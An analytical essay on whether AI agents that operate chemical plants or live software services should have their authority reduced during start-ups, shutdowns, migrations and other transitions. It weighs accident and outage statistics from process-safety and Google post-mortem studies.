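# Should an AI agent's autonomy depend on whether the system it runs is in transition?

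## What a transitional regime is and what it would mean for an agent to cut its own authority

An operating regime is a distinct way that a technical system runs, with its own normal values, procedures and hazards. Chemical plants, computer networks and online services spend most of their time in a regime called the steady state. In this state they do their ordinary work, and their main variables (temperatures and flows in a plant, error rates and response times in a service) stay within their usual limits. A transition, which engineers also call a transient, is a period between steady states, such as a start-up, a shutdown, a switchover to standby equipment, an upgrade, a migration or a recovery after a failure. Companies now let AI agents, programs that choose and carry out their own actions, operate some of these systems, which raises the question of whether an agent should have less freedom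 to act during a transition.

Process engineers use nearly the same definition. *Understanding and Managing the Risk during Transient Operations* (2020), a conference paper on chemical plants, defines a transient operation as the time when a process is passing from one operating state to another. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) defines a start-up as a planned series of steps from an idle state to normal operation, and a shutdown as the reverse, so an idle plant must also count as steady, although it produces nothing. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022), a guide to analysing plant data, uses "transient" for any move between operating points, which would include a routine increase in the feed rate, so anyone who counts accidents "during transitions" must first decide how small a change qualifies.

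### Starting a distillation column, migrating a database

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. A heater at the bottom, the reboiler, boils the liquid. Vapour rises through a stack of trays to a condenser, which turns it into liquid again. Some of that liquid flows back down the column as reflux, and the rest leaves as product. In the steady state, feed goes in and products come out at roughly constant rates.

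A cold column does none of this, and operators must create the conditions in order. In the University of Waterloo's start-up procedure, they first run cooling water through the condenser, normally at the highest flow allowed, because vapour needs somewhere to condense. They then heat the reboiler at its lowest setting until it boils. When vapour reaches the drum at the top, they send all the condensed liquid back down, a condition called total reflux, and gradually raise the heat to the intended load. Then they set the feed and product flows. Finally, they check the record of every process variable and compare the material entering and leaving the column to decide whether it has reached steady state. *Dynamic Simulation for Optimal Operation of Distillation Column Startups* (2014) divides column start-up in an ethylene plant into commissioning, total reflux, and the move to feed and normal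 operation. During start-up, flows begin abruptly because liquid spills from a tray only once the tray has filled, and a controller meant to hold product purity has no product to work on.

The software example is the migration of a live database, where engineers move records from an old store to a new one while customers keep using the service. Willison (2023), summarising an account by Jacqueline Xu of the payments company Stripe, lists four steps: write every new record to both stores, switch reading to the new store, switch writing to it, and delete the old data. Existing records also need copying, which Google Cloud engineers describe as a separate phase of their own migration. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, suggests in its documentation that one store act as leader and the other as follower while both receive writes, and that any write that fails on the follower be recorded.

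How much an operator can undo depends on the step of the migration. While both stores receive every write, the operator can easily switch back to the old one. Once the old store has stopped receiving writes, switching back discards everything customers have done since. An article on the developer site DZone describes engineers discovering at this point that rolling back now requires them to investigate what the true records were.

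The two examples also need different measures of exposure. Exposure is the time spent in a regime, or the number of transitions made, against which accidents are counted. The relative rate is accidents per unit of exposure in transitions divided by accidents per unit of exposure in steady state. A plant that spent a tenth of its hours in transition and had a tenth of its accidents then would have a relative rate of one, however severe those accidents were. Hours suit the column, but a migration can sit for weeks between steps with little happening, so accidents per migration may be more informative. That rate would have to be converted to the same unit as accidents per steady hour before one could be divided by the other.

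### Planned, unplanned and agent-caused transitions

In *Tame Your Transient Operations* (2010), the ExxonMobil engineers Ostrowski and Keim divide a plant's transients into planned and unplanned. Planned transients include the start-up of a major unit, running with a large pump out of service and an unusual change of feedstock. Unplanned ones include runaway reactions, unscheduled shutdowns and operators' emergency actions. Software has the same division. Upgrades, configuration changes and repairs, known generally as management operations, are planned, while crashes and sudden overloads are not. A planned transition often follows an unplanned one, because somebody has to restart the plant. *Understanding and Managing the Risk during Transient Operations* raises the question of whether an emergency shutdown left the equipment in the same safe state as a normal one, and so whether the usual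 start-up procedure still applies.

AI agents can also cause transitions themselves. Microsoft's documentation for Azure SRE Agent, a product for running cloud services (SRE stands for site reliability engineering), gives the example of an agent that finds a web application running slowly because it is short of memory. The agent proposes restarting it, which would cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. The restart is a small shutdown and start-up. If the agent is allowed to act alone, it plans the transition and the service's owners learn of it afterwards. This complicates the proposal, because an agent that held back only once a transition had begun would still be free to start one. A sensible rule would have to cover actions that start a transition as well as those taken during one.

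### What agents now do in operations

An AI agent is a model connected to tools that it uses to act. The model is usually a large language model, which is trained on text and can also write commands and code. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with international partners, describes agents as able to reason, plan and take actions without human intervention. Permissions limit what an agent can do with its tools. In Microsoft's product, permissions determine which resources the agent can reach, and a separate setting called the run mode controls whether it must ask before acting.

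Software operations have gone furthest. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a Google agent called AI Operator that responds first to alerts from live services. It runs several investigations in parallel, selects a remedy, and then waits a set period to see whether the alert clears. A human engineer must accept the remedy for critical operations, but the agent applies it alone for minor incidents. Amazon's equivalent, AWS Ops Agent, investigates incidents and reviews code changes before release. It can also carry out actions that the customer has defined in advance and approves before they run. Agents also help prepare transitions, as when the Google Cloud engineers used one to rewrite the code for their migration.

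These jobs are mostly done in or around transitions. An agent that responds to incidents has little to do in the steady state, so reducing its authority during transitions is nearly the same as reducing it at all times.

The published examples from plants are narrower, and much of the public information comes from vendors. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), part of coverage sponsored by the control-systems maker Yokogawa, describes a distillation column in Japan where operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. A controller that learned by trial and error on a simulator now sets them. It has run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, inside rule-based limits and with the ordinary alarms and automatic trips still active. Operators can switch it off. It is unclear from the article whether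 the controller or the operators bring the column back up after a shutdown, which would be the most useful detail for the present question.

Elsewhere the industry is heading towards more automation in transitions. According to ManufacturingTomorrow, Honeywell has piloted a control room at the petrochemical company Borouge that can run a furnace and a gas unit through specific failure scenarios with no human intervention. In Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*, Axel Lorenz of Siemens recommends systems that recognise start-up, steady state or an abnormal event and execute the approved procedure for it. He expects later systems to move plants between operating modes. Such systems would recognise the regime, as the proposal requires, but would then do more themselves instead of cutting their own authority.

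### The parts of authority

Authority here means the set of actions an agent may take without anyone's approval, and how fast and how widely it may take them. It is distinct from both the agent's capability and its range of tools. Feng and colleagues argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) that developers can decide how far an agent acts without its user, however skilled the agent is. They grade autonomy by the user's role, from operator, who directs the work, to observer, who only watches. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent with few tools and no supervision has high autonomy and low agency, while one with many tools that keeps asking its user has low autonomy and high agency.

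So there is no single dial to turn down. One can shrink the list of actions, for instance to Microsoft's read-only mode, in which an agent monitors and never intervenes. One can leave the list alone and forbid whatever nobody could undo. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require limits on the rate at which agents act, and a dry-run mode that predicts an action's effects before anything changes. One can confine the agent to one machine or one group of customers, or make it wait for a person's consent. For the two examples, the cuts might look like this:

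| What to reduce | Controller on a column that is starting up | Agent on a database in mid-migration |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions | Reads instruments and advises; moves no valves | Queries both stores; changes neither |
| How reversible | May lower the heat; may not send liquid on to the next unit | May switch reading back; may not delete old data |
| How fast | One small adjustment, then a wait for temperatures to settle | One batch of records, then a comparison of the stores |
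| How widely | This column only | A small share of customers |
| With whose approval | The control-room operator confirms each step | The engineer leading the migration confirms each step |

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) defines one state of authority as contained in another if it is no more permissive in any dimension. A reduction in authority must therefore narrow at least one dimension and widen none. Slowing an agent down while letting it act on more machines does not qualify, because neither state is contained in the other.

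Shajari also gives the clearest argument that an agent's authority should change with conditions. People grant authority based on evidence, such as tests of the agent under certain conditions, and when conditions change, that evidence may stop applying even if the agent hasn't changed. Shajari's example is a trading agent tested in ordinary markets. In a severe disruption, it might be limited to smaller positions, trades that a human approves, or recommendations only. An order approved before the disruption may still be waiting in a queue when it hits, so Shajari numbers each successive state of authority and has the system reject any action approved under an old number. Shajari has tested the scheme only on simulated trading, and it works only if something detects the change in conditions.

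Either the agent or the system around it can cut the agent's authority during a transition. Regime-awareness is an agent's ability to recognise that the system is in transition and adjust its authority accordingly. An external limit is a restriction that the surrounding system enforces whatever the agent decides, as when Google's control software sends an agent's request to a human because the live service looks abnormal. The difference matters because an agent that has only decided to hold back still has all its permissions and can change course at the next step.

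### Three claims

The case for regime-awareness rests on three claims, which need separate evidence.

1. Transitions are more dangerous than steady operation: the relative rate is well above one.
2. An agent can recognise a transition, early enough to matter and without too many false alarms.
3. Reducing the agent's authority during a transition then reduces harm.

Safety bodies have long held the first to be true of chemical plants. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Introduction to Operational Readiness* cites physical conditions that are not quite what the safe procedure assumes. The CSB adds that operators are more likely to have conflicting understandings of the unit's state during a start-up.

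Even if they are right, the second claim can fail, because a transition can look like steady operation. A column held at total reflux can settle until its temperatures barely change, and a statistical test for steady state would pass it, though it has no feed and its start-up is half done. A database in the middle of a migration may show ordinary response times. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that monitoring can misread a feature launch or a normal shift in traffic as a failure. *A model of systems with modes and mode transitions* (2021) treats the change from one mode to another as inherently inexact, with an intermediate mode in which the system is still in the old mode but already due to leave it. Alarms also have a detection delay, the time from the start of a change of regime to the alarm that reports it, and the worst may be over by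 then. The people who schedule a planned transition can tell the agent about it, so the agent mainly needs to recognize unplanned ones.

The third claim is the most open to doubt. A high accident rate in transitions does not show that the agent's actions cause the damage, because the rate could be high even if every accident came from a cracked pipe and none from a bad decision. If the agent does less, either a person does more or nobody acts. Passing a task or decision from automation to a person is a handover, and the person may be unprepared. Ostrowski and Keim observe that transients already demand more human intervention than normal running, and that the operator and the written procedure are often the main protection against an accident. If unfamiliar manual work is part of what makes transitions dangerous, a handover adds to the danger. Waiting can also do harm. Google allows the agents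 that gather background on an alert only about two minutes, because any delay in mitigation is harmful. A half-started column or a half-moved database is a bad state to stop in, so stopping there is not necessarily the cautious option.

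## Accident statistics from process plants

Writers on chemical safety usually cite one of two figures to support the first claim, that transitions are more dangerous than steady operation. The CSB states in a safety digest that process safety incidents (releases, fires and explosions, not ordinary workplace injuries such as falls) happen five times more often during start-up than during normal operation. Ostrowski and Keim write in Chemical Processing that a typical refinery or petrochemical plant spends less than 10% of its time in transient operations, yet has "50+%" of its incidents then. The claim is probably right, but both figures are older and weaker than they look.

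### Where the familiar figures come from

The CSB took the "five times" figure from a 1995 guideline by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-sponsored body. The guideline cites the insurance broker Marsh McLennan's 1992 list of large property losses in the hydrocarbon and chemical industries. The CSB applies the figure to process incidents in general, but it comes from a list of very expensive ones, all more than thirty years old.

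The digest also credits the Center with finding that most incidents happen during start-up, although start-up is only a small part of a plant's life. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that incidents happen "five times more often" during start-up. If that means the rate is five times the normal rate, and start-ups have more than half of all incidents, then start-up must last more than a fifth as long as normal operation. If it means five times as many incidents, start-ups would have 83% of the two groups combined, far more than in any study described below.

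*Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021), an enforcement alert from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), cites the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) for the weaker claim that start-ups have a disproportionate number of accidents. The EPA's statement is therefore not independent evidence for that claim.

Ostrowski and Keim's incident figure has a similar history. It comes from three articles that the consultant I. M. Duguid published in 1998. Ostrowski and Keim's own article explains a method for reviewing hazards, but the CSB digest describes it as a 2010 study of incidents in the refining industry, and Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Releases Safety Digest on Startups and Shutdowns* (2018) repeated that description.

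Ten years later, Duguid's *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries* (2008) covered a database that had grown to 1,000 major incidents. The plant was "not in normal operation" in 45% of them, and the share ranged from 37% to 50% across the periods Duguid compared. The paper also advises companies to teach operators that over half of all incidents happen during shutdown, start-up, maintenance and abnormal operations, slightly more than its own count supports. It contains no figures for hours, so Ostrowski and Keim's "less than 10%" is best read as an estimate by experienced engineers.

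### Turning shares into a relative rate

Let *s* be the share of accidents that happen in transitions and *t* the share of time that the plant spends in them. The accident rate in transitions is proportional to s/t, and the rate in steady operation to (1 − s)/(1 − t). The relative rate *R* is the first divided by the second:

R = (s/t) / ((1 − s)/(1 − t))

If half the accidents happen during transitions (s = 0.5), and transitions take up a tenth of the plant's hours (t = 0.1), then s/t is 5, (1 − s)/(1 − t) is 0.56, and R, the first divided by the second, is 9. This means accidents are nine times as frequent per hour during transitions as during the rest of the plant's hours. The ratio s/t is smaller than R because it compares transitions with the plant's average over all its hours, including transitions.

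Small changes in *t* matter a great deal:

| Share of time in transitions | R if transitions have 20% of accidents | R if they have 50% | R if they have 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 | 49 | 114 |
| 5% | 4.8 | 19 | 44 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 9 | 21 |
| 20% | 1 | 4 | 9.3 |

Investigators can count accidents, but they nearly always have to guess what share of its operating hours a plant spends in transition. Guessing 2% instead of 10% multiplies the estimated accident rate in transition, relative to steady operation, by more than five.

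*Necessity of Performing Hazard Evaluations (PHAs) of Non-normal Modes of Operation* (Bridges and Marshall, 2016) cites a compilation of 47 major accidents between 1987 and 2010, 69% of which happened in non-routine operation. Bridges and Marshall say that most continuous plants are shut down for 5% of the year or less, and conclude that a major accident is 30 to 50 times more likely during start-up, shutdown or online maintenance. The calculation is correct for these figures, giving a ratio of 42 if non-routine operation takes up 5% of the year. But crews do online maintenance while the plant is running, so the 5% leaves out those hours. If crews spent another 20% of the year on such work, non-routine operation would take up 25% of the year and the ratio would fall to about 7. Bridges also works for a consultancy that performs the hazard reviews the paper recommends. The paper's other evidence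 is a poll of more than 50 clients.

Similar figures still appear in AIChE's *PHA/HAZOP of Procedures*, a training course description, which cites "industry data" that 45% of accidents happen during start-up and another 30% during shutdown and online maintenance.

Multiplying the hourly rate by the length of a transition gives the risk per transition. If R is 9 and a start-up takes two days, one start-up carries as much risk as 18 days of steady running. An agent that shuts a plant down without good reason therefore causes this extra risk as well as lost production.

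### Three counts of accidents by operating mode

The most detailed count of large losses is by two insurance engineers, Jarvis and Goddard (2017), in *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses*. They started from an insurance database of onshore oil, gas and petrochemical losses above US$50 million between 1996 and 2015. They kept man-made fires and explosions whose causes they could establish, which left 100, about half of them at refineries. They then gave each loss one of four operating modes:

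- normal, meaning steady and within limits;
- maintenance;
- non-routine or infrequent, which covers start-up, planned shutdown, batch operations and switching between pieces of equipment;
- abnormal or unplanned, which covers upsets, trips and emergency responses.

They caution that this is not a detailed statistical analysis.

Jarvis and Goddard chart the modes separately for mechanical failures and for all other losses. Adding the two charts gives about 36 losses in normal operation, 17 in maintenance and 47 in the last two modes, which they call transient. Of those 47, 19 occurred during start-up and 9 during equipment switching, such as changing over parallel pumps or moving from one storage tank to the next while filling. None occurred during planned shutdown.

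The zero for shutdown is informative even without data on the hours spent in each operation, because every restart follows a shutdown. Some of those shutdowns are emergencies, which Jarvis and Goddard count as unplanned events, but only eight losses began with a power failure, an equipment trip or the loss of steam or cooling water. More than twice as many occurred during start-up. A plausible reason is that start-up adds heat, pressure and material to the plant, while shutdown removes them. Grouping the two operations together hides the large difference in their records, and a rule that cut an agent's authority equally in both would probably be too strict in one of them.

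*The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) reports similar percentages for a larger set of 140 losses, but takes them from the 2016 version of Jarvis and Goddard's own analysis. It adds worked examples but no independent statistics.

The best source for small events is the UK's register of offshore leaks, to which operators have reported since October 1992. *Trends in the Causes of Hydrocarbon Loss of Containment Accidents* (Bain, 2021) analysed 5,101 releases up to the end of 2019. Of these, 2,756 (54%) happened during normal production and 1,116 (22%) during start-up or shutdown. Bain concludes that leaks must occur at a higher rate outside normal production, because the other activities are so brief, but the register doesn't record the time spent in each activity, which is needed to measure the difference.

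There are 0.405 start-up and shutdown leaks for every leak in normal production. If *h* is the time spent starting up and shutting down divided by the time spent in normal production, the hourly leak rate during start-up and shutdown is 0.405/*h* times the rate in normal production. It is higher than the normal rate unless *h* exceeds 0.405, or nearly five months of starting up and shutting down for every twelve months of production. It is about 4 times the normal rate if *h* is a tenth, and about 8 times if *h* is a twentieth.

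*Fifteen years of incident analysis* (Kooi, Manuel and Mud, 2020), a study for the Dutch public health institute RIVM, covers 326 incidents that labour inspectors had investigated at major hazard chemical companies between 2004 and 2018. At least half did no damage to the installation. About 60% happened during normal operation, 20% during maintenance, inspection and cleaning, 13% during start-up or commissioning, and 3% during shutdown. Kooi and colleagues say this conflicts with the common view that most incidents happen during maintenance.

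| | Jarvis and Goddard | Bain | Kooi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events counted | 100 losses above US$50 million | 5,101 offshore leaks | 326 incidents at Dutch chemical companies |
| Start-up and shutdown | 19% | 22% | 16% |
| Maintenance | 17% | 7–8% | 20% |
| Normal operation | 36% | 54% | 60% |
| Everything else | 28% | 16–17% | 3% |
| Value of *h* at which the relative rate is one | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

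(Bain's two tables disagree about maintenance, with 344 leaks in one and 422 in the other, hence the range.)

Start-up and shutdown account for between 16% and 22% of events in all three studies, although the studies differ in industry, country and size of event. The share reaches half or more only when the analyst also counts maintenance, equipment switching and upsets. If a fifth of accidents happened during start-up and shutdown, and these took up 5% of the time, the accident rate would be about five times the rate during the rest of the time. That matches the CSB's figure, but the 5% is still a guess.

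It seems safe to conclude that the relative rate is above one for a continuous plant that runs for years between major overhauls, because none of the three break-even values is remotely realistic. However, estimates of the rate could be off by a factor of several. The argument is weaker for batch plants, which fill, heat and empty their reactors for every batch and might well spend a quarter of their time doing so.

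### When "routine operation" includes the start-ups

*Reckless Operation and Maintenance in the Process Industry* (2022) examined 100 significant incidents in seven industries and placed 75% of them in routine operation. This seems to contradict the evidence above, but the study sorts incidents by phase of a plant's life, from commissioning through operation and maintenance to decommissioning. Start-up is not a separate phase, so a restart after a trip would presumably count as operation.

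Jarvis and Goddard's data provide a rough test of whether the difference in definitions explains the disagreement. Sorting their 100 losses by phase of life, with everything except maintenance counted as operation, gives 83 losses in operation and 17 in maintenance. The corresponding figures in the 2022 study are 75 and 22. The causes are also similar. Equipment failure makes up 60% of the immediate causes in the 2022 study's operation phase, and mechanical failures make up about half of Jarvis and Goddard's 83 operation losses. The difference in definitions is therefore large enough to account for the whole disagreement. The 2022 study also reports that the vast majority of its maintenance incidents took place during shutdown and start-up, which runs counter to its main finding.

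Definitions can also exaggerate the danger of transitions. Most accidents begin when the process leaves its normal limits. If analysts classify these accidents as "abnormal operation", they will concentrate in that category whatever the plant was doing beforehand. Jarvis and Goddard put 17 losses there, including four that began with a blockage. Without those 17, their transient losses fall from 47 to 30, fewer than the 36 in normal operation. Kooi and colleagues have no such category, so they presumably count an upset during ordinary production as normal operation. Their most common activity before an incident was adding or removing a substance, and Jarvis and Goddard might have classed some of that work as batch operation or equipment switching.

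Another difficulty is that one section of a plant can be in transition while the rest is not. *Root causes of hydrocarbon leaks on offshore petroleum installations* (Vinnem and Røed, 2015) covers all 78 leaks above 0.1 kilograms per second from process equipment on Norwegian installations between 2008 and 2014. About 60% happened while people were working by hand on systems that are normally under pressure, most often for preventive maintenance. For this work, a crew isolates one section, empties it, opens it and later refills it. That section goes through a shutdown and a start-up, while the rest of the platform may be producing steadily.

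The Dutch data show the same pattern. Kooi and colleagues found that in 29% of incidents somebody had not started a process or activity safely, but only 13% of incidents happened during start-up or commissioning, so at least 16% involved an unsafe start at some other time. An agent that relied on plant-wide temperatures and flows to detect transitions would miss many of these smaller ones. It would do better to check whether anyone is opening, isolating or reconnecting the equipment it is about to act on.

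### Do expensive accidents give a biased picture?

Accidents outside normal operation make up 64% of the large losses in Jarvis and Goddard's data and 69% of the major accidents that Bridges and Marshall cite. They make up about 45% of the leaks in Bain's data and under 40% of the Dutch incidents. The difference could mean that transitions mainly produce the rare disasters, or that lists of expensive accidents are an unrepresentative sample.

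Inclusion in such lists certainly depends on more than danger. Jarvis and Goddard's threshold counts damage and lost production, so an accident that kills people but does little damage may not appear. Accidents at expensive sites also reach the threshold more easily. Oil & Gas Journal's *Analysis Shows Process Industry Accident Losses Rising*, which covers losses up to about 1990, attributes the high average loss in gas processing to the size of the plants and the concentration of equipment in them.

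Bain's data come from a single register with consistent definitions, so leaks of different severity can be compared. Start-up and shutdown account for 20% of minor leaks, 24% of significant leaks and 19% of major leaks, while normal production accounts for 53% to 55% at each level. The share of leaks in each operating mode therefore hardly changes with severity, at least offshore, and the differences between the studies probably come more from how they define the modes. A "major" leak in the register can still be far smaller than a US$50 million fire, so the shares could still differ among the very largest accidents.

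About 36% of the holes behind maintenance leaks are wider than 10 millimetres, against 12% in normal production, although Bain notes that crews had almost emptied some of the leaking equipment. In the Dutch incidents, maintenance accounts for 20% of the events and 31% of the victims, while start-up accounts for 13% and 15%. Start-up accidents seem to be more frequent per hour than accidents in normal running, but not much worse.

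### The pandemic as a natural experiment

If the number of transitions changed sharply while everything else stayed the same, researchers could see how transitions affect accidents without having to guess what share of the time plants spend in them. The Covid-19 pandemic partly met these conditions. Many sites postponed their turnarounds, the planned shutdowns in which crews overhaul a plant, and so avoided the start-ups that follow.

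Marsh's *Focus on* (2022), which introduces a later edition of the broker's list of large losses, reports that 2020 and 2021 added only two accidents to the 100 largest, after seven, four and three in the preceding two-year periods. Marsh suggests that less maintenance and fewer transient operations probably helped. But it also mentions that many plants were running well below their limits and that sites had put new projects on hold, either of which could have had the same effect. The drop could also be due to chance, since an average of 4.7 accidents per two years, as in the earlier periods, would produce two or fewer about one time in six.

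The American Petroleum Institute (API) reports larger counts, from about 100 US refineries. Tier 1 events, the more serious class, fell from 102 in 2019 to 85 in 2020, and Tier 2 events fell from 264 to 182. Both rose in 2021, to 96 and 219. We would expect this pattern if refineries put off risky work for a year and then caught up.

The evidence from rates is less clear. API divides events by hours worked, and the Tier 1 rate rose only slightly in 2020, from 0.0608 to 0.0612. Together, the counts and rates imply that hours worked fell by about 17%, the same proportion as Tier 1 events. Turnarounds employ many contractors, so postponing them reduces hours worked as well as transitions. A rate per hour worked can therefore hide a drop in events caused by fewer transitions. API also warns against reading much into year-to-year changes.

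There is some evidence of harm from restarts. *Understanding our chemical accident risks* (Wood, 2020), a presentation from the European Commission's accident-hazards bureau, lists four fatal accidents connected with shutdowns and start-ups that the pandemic caused, two in India and one each in Italy and South Korea. We can't calculate an accident rate from these four cases without a count of the plants that restarted safely. The pandemic figures broadly fit the claim that transitions are dangerous, but they also fit several other explanations.

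More recent statistics have the same gap. API's series now runs to 2025, when the Tier 1 rate was 0.0574, but the published summary has no breakdown by operating mode. IOGP's *Safety performance indicators* (2025), from the international association of oil and gas producers, covers 2024 and also divides events by hours worked. The missing step may be small, because companies already report the mode of operation for every event, according to API's description of its survey. If they also reported how many hours each unit spent in each mode, API could calculate the relative rate directly.

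### Operating errors and decaying equipment

The lack of data on hours matters less when asking which kinds of failure concentrate in transitions. Two kinds of failure at the same plants share the same hours, so dividing one relative rate by the other cancels the hours, and the comparison needs only failure counts.

Jarvis and Goddard separate 43 "mechanical integrity failures", in which pipework, a vessel, a joint or a seal gave way, from the other 57 losses. Corrosion, which they define to include other forms of material damage, caused about four-fifths of the 43. Of the 43, 72% happened during normal operation, compared with 9% of the 57. Bain separates leaks with only design or equipment causes from leaks with only operational or procedural causes.

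| Type of failure | In transitions | In normal operation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical integrity (Jarvis and Goddard) | 11 | 31 | 0.35 |
| All other causes (Jarvis and Goddard) | 36 | 5 | 7.2 |
| Design or equipment only (Bain) | 454 | 1,623 | 0.28 |
| Operation or procedure only (Bain) | 358 | 398 | 0.90 |

In Jarvis and Goddard's data, the relative rate for non-mechanical losses is about 20 times that for mechanical ones. The 95% interval is wide, from about 6 to 65, because one of the cells contains only five losses. Part of the gap comes from their classification, which excludes from the mechanical group any failure caused by operation outside safe limits. But the ratio is still 17 when the whole abnormal category is left out. Bain's much larger offshore sample gives a ratio of 3.2, with little statistical uncertainty. This is probably the better guide to ordinary incidents,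 though in both datasets the relative rate is higher for non-mechanical events.

Operating errors concentrate in transitions. Jarvis and Goddard add that losses from poor operating practice are unusual in steady running. In start-ups they repeatedly found missing checklists, poor communication between shifts, too few staff and operators who had not followed procedures. They also warn that companies often rely on procedures to make up for a weak design, so an "operating error" may have originated in the design.

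Corrosion, by contrast, damages pipework over years of steady running, and most of the resulting failures happen then. But eight of the mechanical failures happened during start-up, when changing conditions exposed weaknesses that had gone unnoticed in the steady state. If transitions last a tenth as long as normal operation, the ratios in the table imply that equipment failures are also about three times as frequent per hour in transitions as in normal operation. Bain counts 566 corrosion leaks but does not sort them by operating mode, so corrosion cannot be separated from other equipment faults in the offshore data.

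By holding back, an AI agent could avoid only some of these leaks. An operational or procedural cause contributed to 59% of the offshore leaks during start-up and shutdown, and the other 41% would probably have happened however cautious the operator was. Some of the 59% involved incorrectly fitted parts or poor inspections, which an agent adjusting valves from a control system would neither cause nor prevent.

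Operational or procedural causes contributed to 656 leaks during start-up and shutdown and to 1,115 during normal production. The rate per hour is almost certainly higher during start-up and shutdown, which is a reason to direct scarce human attention there first. But an agent that was careful only in those periods would be less careful when most of these leaks happen.

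## Outage studies from software operations

Software engineering has a counterpart to the chemical industry's "five times" figure. The *Introduction* to Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system, but gives no data or reference. It also uses "change" broadly. An earlier passage counts a new type of user traffic as a change, along with new configurations and new features, though operators schedule only the last two.

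The closest published support is Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, an appendix to a companion book. It covers thousands of post-mortems (reports that engineers write after serious outages) from 2010 to 2017. New software releases triggered 37% of the outages and configuration changes triggered 31%, for a total of 68%. Changes in user behaviour triggered another 9%, which brings the total to 77% under the broader definition.

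The appendix lists only the eight most common triggers, yet their shares add up to exactly 100%. If any outage had another trigger, Google must have calculated the shares within those eight, and the true figure for releases and configuration changes is below 68%. A trigger is also different from a root cause, which is the underlying weakness that the trigger exposes. For example, a release can set off an outage by exposing a bug written months earlier. The same appendix lists software as the root cause of 41% of outages, failures in the development process as the root cause of 20%, and poor deployment planning as the root cause of only 7%.

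### How often is an operation in progress anyway?

Govindan, Minei and colleagues (2016), in *Evolve or Die*, analysed 103 post-mortems of failures in Google's networks over two years. In nearly 70 of them (about 68%), a management operation was in progress on the network element that failed, such as a border router or the set of switches connecting a cluster's servers. This figure matches the 68% above by coincidence, since Google's appendix counts outages triggered by a change, whereas *Evolve or Die* counts failures that happened during an operation. The paper notes that the operation may not have been the root cause.

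A count of failures during operations means little until we know how often operations are in progress when nothing fails. Suppose that 68% of failures happen during operations. By the relative-rate formula used for plants, failures are 40 times as frequent per hour during operations as at other times if operations are in progress on an element 5% of the time. If operations are in progress half the time, failures are only 2.1 times as frequent. If operations are in progress 68% of the time, failures are equally frequent during operations and at other times.

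Govindan and colleagues don't report this share of time, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Google scheduled 58 network operations in a typical week. Upgrading a border router could take more than eight hours, work on one cluster's power supply was due to last over 30 hours, and splitting a large router in two was due to last five days. If each operation took eight hours, 58 of them would take 464 hours. A week has 168 hours, so on average nearly three operations would be in progress at any moment. Somewhere in the network, then, an operation was almost always in progress.

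The share for a single element would be far lower. In a network of 100 elements, 464 hours of operations a week would keep each element busy about 3% of the time. This lower figure is the relevant one because the study counts operations on the element that failed, so the relative rate was probably well above one. That is still a rough guess, because the count of 58 leaves out some automated operations and Google wrote a post-mortem only for the first occurrence of each failure. Govindan and colleagues therefore warn against using the number to estimate how often operations fail.

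The base-rate problem is worse inside a data centre. Liu, Scott and colleagues, in *CAPA*, a later paper from Google, list how often the company operates on its cluster networks, which connect the servers in a data centre:

| Operation | Average frequency per cluster | Roughly, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing capacity | Once in 3.6 months | 3 |
| Upgrading switch software | Once in 4 weeks | 13 |
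| Upgrading controller software | Once in 2 weeks | 26 |
| Repairing hardware | Once in 35 minutes | 15,000 |

The paper doesn't report how long repairs take. If repairs began at random moments, one every 35 minutes on average, and each lasted *d* minutes, the chance of finding at least one in progress would be 1 − e^(−d/35). That is 63% for 35-minute repairs and 97% for two-hour repairs. For 40-minute repairs it is 68%, so someone checking a healthy cluster at random moments would find a repair in progress as often as Govindan and colleagues found an operation in progress on a failed element. Real repairs probably cluster in working hours, which would lower these percentages somewhat.

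Liu and colleagues define steady state as the absence of ongoing management operations. By that definition, a cluster with two-hour repairs would be in steady state about 3% of the time, and an agent that cut its authority during every operation would almost never have full authority. The rule would be more usable if it left out repairs, because the other 42 or so operations, at a day each, would take up about 12% of the year. As in a plant, the agent could also consider only operations on the equipment it is about to touch.

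### Caused by a change, during a change, or after one

People discussing outages often conflate three claims: that a change caused the outage, that the outage happened during a change, and that a change introduced a fault that took effect later. Each claim needs different evidence and would justify different limits on an agent.

Liu and colleagues make the causal claim. They state that at least 58% of Google's cluster-network outages since 2018 result from management operations. If they are right, the base-rate problem largely disappears, because operations that cause outages must raise the outage rate however common they are. Let *c* be the share of outages that operations cause and *t* the share of time with an operation in progress. Assume that the outages caused by operations happen while those operations are running, and that all other outages are spread evenly over time. The relative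 rate is then:

R = 1 + c / ((1 − c) × t)

For c = 0.58 this never falls below 2.4, even as *t* approaches 100%. The table compares it with what follows from timing alone.

| Share of time with an operation in progress | R if 68% of outages happen during operations | R if operations cause 58% of outages |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 29 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| 68% | 1 | 3.0 |
| 97% | 0.07 | 2.4 |

The causal figure is therefore more useful, although it is smaller. It depends on the judgement of the people who wrote the post-mortems, and they can nearly always find an operation to blame if one is nearly always in progress. Google has some protection against wrongly blaming an operation because, according to Govindan and colleagues, its engineers confirm a root cause by reproducing the failure, or parts of it, in the field or in a laboratory.

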